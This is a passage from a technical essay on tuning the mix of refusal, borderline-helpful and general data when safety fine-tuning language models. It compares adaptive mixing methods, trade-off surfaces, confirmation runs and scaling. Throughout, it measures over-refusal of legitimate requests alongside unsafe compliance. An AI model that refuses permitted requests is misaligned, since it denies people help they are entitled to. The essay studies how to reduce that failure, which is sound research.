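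But the merged models shouldn't count as extra runs when calculating standard errors. If the refusal-heavy corner model is unusually cautious because of its random seed, every merged model that includes it will be somewhat more cautious too, and evaluating a hundred of them won't average that out. Training each corner model with a second seed would show how much this matters.

### AutoMixAlign: adjusting the blend during training

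The main method in *AutoMixAlign* lets the training program change the blend as the model learns. The developer first trains a specialist on each dataset and records its loss on every example. The program then trains one general model and tries to match all the specialists. If $\mathcal{L}(\theta,z)$ is the general model's DPO loss on example $z$, and $\theta_i$ is the specialist for dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$, the method looks for

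$$\min_\theta\max_i\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{D}_i}\max\{\mathcal{L}(\theta,z)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_i,z),\,0\}.$$

The difference in the braces is the *excess loss*. Setting negative values to zero stops the model from training further on examples where it already does as well as the specialist. The outer maximum focuses the optimization on the dataset where the general model is furthest behind the specialist.

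One version draws equally from the datasets and changes the weight of each one's loss. At every step, it multiplies a dataset's weight by the exponential of its average excess loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, if two datasets have equal weights and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, the first one's weight rises to

$$\frac{e^{0.3}}{e^{0.3}+e^{0.1}}\approx0.55.$$

The program then moves the weights a tenth of the way back towards equality, so with two datasets, neither weight can fall below 5%. The other version changes how often the program draws from each dataset and weights all drawn examples equally.

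Corrado and colleagues tested both versions on the helpfulness and harmlessness data:

| Training method | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Non-toxic on ToxiGen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.3 | 8.6 | 51.6% | 31.9 |
| All data pooled | 41.2 | 6.9 | 99.99% | 49.4 |
| Equal draws from each dataset | 44.2 | 15.5 | 99.9% | 53.2 |
| Even merge of the specialists | 39.4 | 12.2 | 99.96% | 50.5 |
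| AutoMixAlign, changing weights | 44.6 | 16.2 | 99.7% | 53.5 |
| AutoMixAlign, changing draws | 44.6 | 16.9 | 99.99% | 53.8 |

Both versions did much better than pooling the data, but only slightly better than equal draws from the two datasets. The IFEval lead over equal draws is two of the test's 541 prompts, and the researchers evaluated one model per method.

Equal draws did badly in another experiment, which used a different helpfulness dataset and added coding data. They averaged 45.0 over five tests, compared with 51.0 for pooling the data, 51.5 for merging, and 54.4 and 53.2 for the two versions of AutoMixAlign. AutoMixAlign's main advantage may be that it did well in both experiments, since a developer could not have known beforehand which simple rule would fail.

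The version that changes weights can be slow when there are many small datasets. In a test with one safety dataset and ten small coding datasets, it drew only about 1,100 safety examples in a full pass, and the model's ToxiGen score never exceeded 90%. Changing how often each dataset was sampled instead raised the score to almost 100%.

The whole procedure takes about twice as many training steps as an ordinary DPO run, far fewer than a dozen separate runs would take. But the developer has little control over the result, because the program balances excess losses, and a small excess loss on refusals doesn't guarantee unsafe compliance below 3% or any particular rate of over-refusal. The researchers also warn that the results may not carry over from DPO to supervised fine-tuning.

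### DynamixSFT and FastMix

*DYNAMIXSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the data mixture during supervised fine-tuning and needs no specialists. At regular intervals, it takes a trial training step on each dataset, records how much the loss on that dataset falls and then undoes the step. It draws more often from datasets with larger falls, while staying close to their original proportions. Relative to proportional sampling, this raised the average score on ten benchmarks by up to 5.1% on the Tülu 2 collection and 5.3% on Tülu 3. For example, the average for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 50.0 to 52.6 on Tülu 2.

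None of the ten benchmarks measured refusals, and the reward could work poorly with safety data. Refusals resemble one another, so a single training step may sharply reduce their loss. The program might then add refusals because they are easy to learn, and the reward would not measure whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests.

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, use a separate validation set to choose the blend, so the developer decides what counts as an improvement. They train one proxy model and treat each share $x_i$ as a weight on that component's training loss. After a training step with learning rate $\eta$, the effect of the share on the validation loss is approximately

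$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}}{\partial x_i}=-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_i.$$

If training on component $i$ moves the weights in a direction that reduces the validation loss, the product of the gradients is positive and the program raises that component's share. In a fine-tuning test with eight kinds of data, the search took 2.2 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the resulting blend scored an average of 65.4. CLIMB, which trained 64 proxy models in several rounds, took 117 GPU-hours and reached 59.9.

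The method requires a target that changes smoothly with the weights, and a refusal rate doesn't. Tan, Wu and colleagues tried to estimate gradients for such measures by making small changes, but the search rarely converged, so they recommend using a loss instead. A safety team could use the loss on refusals of harmful requests plus the loss on helpful answers to harmless ones, but it would still have to check that a lower loss led to better refusal rates. Tan, Wu and colleagues also warn that proxy models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters gave very noisy blends, and that the search can favour short-term gains because it optimises only one step ahead.

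### What remains when priorities change

An adaptive method produces one blend or one model. If the developer later decides that over-refusal matters more, there is no fitted surface for choosing another blend. With AutoMixAlign, even the blend it found may not be reusable, because the proportions changed throughout training. Corrado and colleagues tried training with the proportions fixed at their average over an adaptive run. In the experiment with coding data, this barely affected the score of the version that reweights the datasets (54.1 instead of 54.4), but the score of the version that changes how often each dataset is sampled fell from 53.2 to 50.7.

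FastMix takes little enough compute that a developer could repeat it with different priorities. Five searches that weight the two validation losses differently would take about 11 GPU-hours at the reported rate and give five candidate blends along the trade-off. The developer would still need to train and evaluate a full model on each blend to learn its refusal rate.

If a new jailbreak appears, a developer who has saved the three corner models can merge them in any proportions and test the result without more training. A response surface can also be reused, but for each new response the developer has to evaluate every saved model from the design and fit another equation. Those models were trained on real blends, though, so the surface's predictions don't depend on a merged model behaving like one trained on the corresponding blend.

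For a first safety experiment, it therefore makes sense to start by training the corner models and a model on the centre blend. If merging the corner models gives about the same unsafe compliance and over-refusal as training on the centre blend, the developer can use merging to decide where the remaining runs should go. If it doesn't, the four trained models are still the first four runs of the planned design.

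## Choosing a blend, confirming it and comparing the cost of each method

After the planned runs, a developer has one fitted surface for unsafe compliance and another for over-refusal. In the invented example, unsafe compliance is lowest near the refusal corner and over-refusal is lowest near the borderline-helpful corner, so no blend is best on both. The developer has to judge how much over-refusal is worth accepting to prevent one more harmful answer, because statistics can't determine that. Each method of choosing a blend expresses this judgement differently.

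### Listing the trade-offs

A blend belongs to the *Pareto set* if no other blend improves one response without making the other worse. For the example's quadratic surfaces, every blend in this set with 2% to 10% unsafe compliance lies on the side of the smaller triangle where general data is at its 30% minimum.

| Predicted unsafe compliance | Refusals / borderline-helpful / general | Predicted over-refusal |
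|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 / 45 / 30 | 8.7% |
| 7% | 30 / 40 / 30 | 11.2% |
| 5% | 33 / 37 / 30 | 13.5% |
| 3% | 37 / 33 / 30 | 16.7% |
| 2% | 40 / 30 / 30 | 18.9% |

Making the list requires no value judgement beyond the choice of responses, and the list shows how the trade-off between safety and over-refusal changes. Lowering unsafe compliance from 10% to 7% raises over-refusal by 0.8 points for each point of reduction, while lowering it from 3% to 2% raises over-refusal by 2.2 points.

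General data stays at its minimum because neither response measures general ability. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on their even split, which contains no general data, the model lost between 1.5 and 2.1 points on three of four tests of knowledge and mathematics. The developer should therefore fit a surface for general ability before lowering the 30% floor, even though the best predicted blends lie on it.

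### A limit on unsafe compliance

The simplest rule is to set a limit on one response and minimise the other. If the limit is 5% unsafe compliance, this rule accepts a blend at 4.9% and rejects one at 5.1%, even if the second refuses far fewer legitimate requests.

On the side where $z_3=0$, the quadratic for unsafe compliance becomes $30-75z_1+46z_1^2$, which equals 5 at $z_1=0.47$. The chosen blend is therefore $z=(0.47,\,0.53,\,0)$, or 33% refusals, 37% borderline-helpful answers and 30% general instructions. Its predicted over-refusal rate is 13.5%.

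If the developer adds the run at the centre and fits a special cubic, the choice moves to about $(0.38,\,0.48,\,0.14)$. This is 28/34/38 in real shares, and its predicted over-refusal is 12.0%. The two predictions differ by 1.5 points, less than the 2.5-point error of a single run. The developer would need about 44 runs of each blend to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

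The blends differ more in how certain we can be that they meet the limit. The table gives each blend's predicted unsafe compliance under three equations.

| Blend | Quadratic | Special cubic | Quadratic on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 / 37 / 30 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 28 / 34 / 38 | 8.1% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The second blend meets the limit only under the special cubic, which relies on one run at the centre. The first looks safer, but the agreement between its three predictions is weaker evidence than it seems because the blend is very close to the midpoint of the side. All three equations nearly repeat the result measured there, so they would all be wrong if that result was good only by chance.

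A blend with predicted unsafe compliance of exactly 5% has about an even chance of exceeding 5%, so the developer also has to decide how confident to be of meeting the limit. If the run error for unsafe compliance is 1 point, aiming for a prediction of 3.4% gives 95% confidence. That leads to a blend of 36/34/30 and raises predicted over-refusal to about 16%.

The limit should apply to the whole product, including any filter that screens its answers. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a filter that cut unsafe answers in English by 75% and raised false refusals by 25% when it checked the model's output. If the same percentages held in the invented example, the 25/45/30 blend with this filter would have 2.5% unsafe compliance and 10.9% over-refusal, better than the unfiltered blends with similar safety. A filter may not work equally well with every blend, so the developer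 should test the chosen blend and filter together.

### Why an average can hide a safety failure

Another option is to minimise a weighted average of the two rates. With equal weights, the example's quadratics give a blend of about 30/40/30, which has 7.0% unsafe compliance and 11.2% over-refusal. Its average is 9.1%, slightly below the 9.3% of the blend that meets the limit. Equal weights count a harmful answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, so this blend has two more points of unsafe compliance in exchange for 2.3 points less over-refusal.

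More weight on safety would fix this case. On the fitted surfaces at the 5% limit, lowering unsafe compliance by one point raises over-refusal by about 1.3 points, so weighting unsafe compliance about 1.3 times as heavily as over-refusal gives the same blend as the limit. But a limit is easier to state in advance, because the developer can calculate this ratio only after fitting the surfaces, and a new dataset would change it.

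Averaging over several tests can hide even more. Li and colleagues rank datasets by a harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness, each averaged over several test sets. On Qwen3.5-9B, their dataset scored highest of the eight they compared, at 87.1. The model trained on it gave unsafe answers to 26.2% of the prompts in one jailbreak test, although its average over all six safety tests was 9.7%. A model trained on 19,000 examples from another dataset gave unsafe answers to 8.8% of those jailbreak prompts, but scored only 74.0 because it refused too many legitimate requests. Neither model is obviously the right choice, but the combined score doesn't show the first model's weakness against jailbreaks, so a developer who cares about them should set a separate limit for them.

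### Desirability

In 1980, Derringer and Suich proposed a combined score that can reject unacceptable results. As NIST's *Multiple responses* explains, the developer converts each response $Y$ into a *desirability* between 0 and 1. For a response that should be low, with target $T$ and largest acceptable value $U$,

$$d=\begin{cases}1 & Y<T\\[2pt] \left(\dfrac{U-Y}{U-T}\right)^{s} & T\le Y\le U\\[4pt] 0 & Y>U.\end{cases}$$

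The exponent $s$ controls how quickly a response's score falls as the response moves away from its target. For two responses, the overall score is the geometric mean of their individual scores, $D=\sqrt{d_1d_2}$, so $D$ is zero if either response is unacceptable.

Suppose the developer sets $T=1\%$ and $U=5\%$ for unsafe compliance, $T=5\%$ and $U=25\%$ for over-refusal, and $s=1$ for both. The best blend is then about 39/31/30, with 2.2% unsafe compliance and 18.5% over-refusal. This is much more cautious than the blend chosen using the 5% limit, because a result at the limit has zero desirability.

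The value judgements are in the choice of $T$, $U$ and $s$, and their effects are hard to foresee. If the developer raises the largest acceptable over-refusal from 25% to 40%, the best blend moves to 1.0% unsafe compliance and 21.8% over-refusal. A developer might pick 40% casually, expecting no candidate to come near it, and still get a model that refuses 3 percentage points more of its legitimate requests.

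Desirability also does not account for the uncertainty of the predictions. In Derringer and Suich's tyre-tread example, which has four responses and is reproduced by NIST, the best setting gave the rubber's stiffness a perfect desirability of 1.0, although NIST calls the fitted equation for stiffness "quite poor". For two responses, a limit with an explicit margin seems better because managers can understand and dispute it. Desirability becomes more useful with five or six responses, when a list of trade-offs is too long to read.

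### Confirmation runs

Noise partly determines which blend is chosen. In the example, a 1-point error in predicted unsafe compliance moves the chosen share of refusals by about 2 percentage points. NIST describes a procedure, published by Box and Hunter in 1954, for calculating a region that probably contains the true optimum. It also stresses running new experiments at the estimated optimum.

A sensible plan is to train three new models on the chosen blend and three on a similar alternative, using new random seeds and newly sampled examples. Here the candidates could be 36/34/30, which has a safety margin, and 28/34/38, which ranks higher under the special cubic model. Both have the same share of borderline-helpful answers, so the comparison shows what happens when general instructions replace some refusals. All six models should be tested on new prompts, since a blend can score well partly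 because it happened to suit the old ones.

Stat-Ease's *Confirmation* recommends comparing the average of the new runs with a *prediction interval*. If $\hat y$ is the predicted response, $v$ the variance of that prediction in units of $\sigma^2$, and $n_c$ the number of new runs, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\hat y\pm1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{v+\frac1{n_c}}.$$

For over-refusal at the 33/37/30 blend, the six-run lattice gives $v=0.99$. With $\sigma=2.5$, the interval is 13.5% plus or minus 6.9 points for one new run and 5.6 points for the average of three. More new runs can't reduce the margin below 4.9 points, because they don't remove the error in the original fit. Stat-Ease's *confirmation tips* treat an average outside the interval as a failure to confirm the equation, but an interval this wide would detect only a large error.

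Passing this test doesn't mean that the model meets the safety limit either. With a run error of 1 point for unsafe compliance and three new runs, the interval around a prediction of 5.0% extends to 7.3%, so an average of 6.5% would pass the test but exceed the limit. The developer therefore needs a separate test of the limit. With three models and 1,000 new harmful prompts, the average must be about 3.6% or lower to give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

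The final check should include harms that the original tests left out. Meta's researchers found that safety training in English did not transfer readily to other languages, and they also tested long documents, web search and prompts containing many examples of bad behaviour. If a model gives no unsafe answers to $n$ prompts of a new kind, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. With 300 prompts, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%.

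The developer should also test the model in the prompt format that the product will use, because a refusal rate measured in one format may not hold in another. Before safety training, Menezes and colleagues tried their Portuguese model with chat formats that were not in its training data. Its average confidence in each token fell from 0.66 to 0.35, and it answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photo.

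### Moving to a larger model

A team that experiments on a small model must also check whether its blend suits the large one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* has the most direct published evidence. Meta's researchers trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on different mixtures of safety and helpfulness data. The smaller model needed a larger proportion of safety data to become about as safe as the larger one, and keeping both unsafe answers and false refusals low was harder with the smaller model. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing harmful requests from borderline ones. In a later stage of preference training, they used different safety blends for different model sizes.

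The published account gives no proportions, so another team can't calculate a correction from it, and two model sizes from one family are not enough to establish a general rule. If the pattern does hold, a blend chosen on a small model would make a larger one more cautious than necessary, which a developer can fix by removing refusals. Using a large model's blend on a small one is riskier, because the small model might comply with too many harmful requests.

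Size isn't the only thing that matters. Li and colleagues trained two models of similar size on exactly the same 2,400 examples:

| Starting model | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, already trained on general instructions | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, pretrained only | 9.7% | 15.9% |

With a 5% limit, this blend would pass on the first model and fail on the second. The ranking of the eight datasets was more consistent between the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.76 calculated from the published scores. Those datasets differ in content and size as well as proportions, so this is only indirect evidence that a ranking of blends would transfer. The trade-off in *DataRx* generally ran in the same direction on all three models tested, so its direction may be more stable than its exact position.

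The capacity-aware mixture law of Li, Gu and Zhang offers a way to model the effect of size. They predict validation loss from the blend $r$ and the number of parameters $M$:

$$L(r,M)=C+\sum_i\frac{K_i}{\langle t_i,r\rangle^{\alpha_i}M^{\beta_i}}.$$

Each term represents a hidden type of content, and $\langle t_i,r\rangle$ is the amount of it in the blend. If all the $\beta_i$ are equal, a larger model reduces every term by the same factor and the best blend stays the same. If they differ, the best blend changes with size. For two components with $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=\alpha$, each containing only its own type of content, the best ratio is

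$$\frac{r_1}{r_2}=\left(\frac{K_1}{K_2}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}M^{(\beta_2-\beta_1)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

The component whose loss falls more slowly with model size should therefore get a larger share as the model grows. The shift can be small. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta$ values that differ by 0.1, making the model ten times larger changes an even split to 54/46.

Li, Gu and Zhang fitted the law to models with up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose a blend for one with 55 billion. These models use only about 2% of their parameters for each token. The chosen blend scored 53.2% on a weighted average of seven benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for a blend copied from small models. The two methods differed in how they chose a blend as well as in how they treated model size, so the 1.8-point gain may not all come from accounting for size. As models grew, the best share of knowledge data rose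 and the shares of mathematics and code fell.

None of this data concerned refusals. But the researchers also found that, for the same compute, predictions were most accurate when most runs used the smallest and largest models and few used sizes in between. A safety team could do something similar by mapping the triangle on a small model and then training the final model on three blends, such as 28/42/30, 33/37/30 and 38/32/30. On the example's quadratic, unsafe compliance falls from 8.0% at the first of these blends to 2.7% at the third. If the large model's three results are all lower than the quadratic's values, the team can interpolate between them to find a blend with fewer refusals that still meets the limit.

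### How many runs each method needs

| Method | 3 components | 8 components | 17 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-factor sweeps | 13 | 33 | 69 |
| Quadratic lattice | 6 | 36 | 153 |
| $3(m+1)$ random runs | 12 | 27 | 54 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 20–50 | 10–60 | about 100 |

The sweeps test each component at five levels, keep the ratios of the others fixed and share one central run. The lattice row gives the minimum number of runs needed to fit a full quadratic model, without repeats or check blends. The third row uses Olmix's rule for $m$ components, which assumes the log-linear model. Chen and colleagues tested this rule on six or more components.

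Bayesian optimisation has no fixed requirement, so the last row shows how many runs researchers have used. For three components, the range starts at the number of runs after which Chew and colleagues saw their ranking of methods settle, and ends at the total in their searches with real training. Those searches chose a separate blend for each of two stages, so a single blend might need fewer runs. The middle entry comes from DUET's nine datasets and depends on whether its 50 warm-start runs are counted. For 17 components, Chen and colleagues list 101 runs for *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*.

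With three components, the lattice takes the fewest runs and the least planning. Three sweeps through a common centre can also determine a full quadratic, but they take twice as many runs. With more components, one sweep per component is no longer enough to determine the full quadratic. A quadratic in eight components has 28 independent curvature terms, and eight sweeps measure only eight combinations of them.

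Most fine-tuning teams would find it hard to justify the 153 runs that a full quadratic model needs for 17 components. The 54-run rule looks much easier to justify, but it saves runs by leaving out separate terms for pairs of components. A team that expects particular pairs to matter, such as refusals and their counterexamples, could group its datasets into three or four components instead.

The minimum of six runs is also too few in practice. The 12-run design from earlier sections includes check blends and repeats, and six confirmation runs bring the total to 18. For a dataset as small as that of Li and colleagues, the 18 runs take about 18 GPU-hours and, with enough GPUs, two rounds of training.

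### A fair trial against an expert

The Manacá team needed three runs to reach a good blend, fewer than any entry in the table. A fair trial would have to test whether experts can reliably find a good blend this quickly, and whether a planned design finds a better one with the same resources.

The main outcome should be each delivered model's over-refusal rate on new prompts, and any model that exceeds the agreed limit on unsafe compliance should count as a failure. The organisers should also record general ability, GPU-hours, elapsed days and hours of human work. Comparing each method's best available blend after 3, 6 and 12 runs would show whether experts make faster progress at first and mixture designs give better results later.

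Experts should compete against the mixture design under two sets of rules. In the first, nobody may change the examples, so the trial measures skill at choosing proportions. In the second, both sides may spend the same number of hours improving the data, so the trial measures what a real team could achieve, including what it gains from reading the model's failures. A third group could use an even split, because beating an expert means little if a default blend does as well.

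The sample size is the number of experts, because one expert's twelve runs are not independent tests of expertise. Suppose each expert is paired with a design, and the difference in over-refusal between the two has a standard deviation of 4 points across pairs. Detecting an average difference of 3 points with 80% power would take about 14 pairs, or 336 runs, with 12 runs each for the expert and the design. At one GPU-hour per run, many university groups could afford this.

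The organisers could reduce the cost further by training two models on each of the 91 blends in the smaller triangle, in steps of 5 percentage points, and saving all their answers. Any number of experts and search programs could then compete by looking up results from those 182 runs, and the experts would be allowed to read the answers. This approach would work only for fixed data, but it would produce the first detailed map of how refusals change across the triangle.
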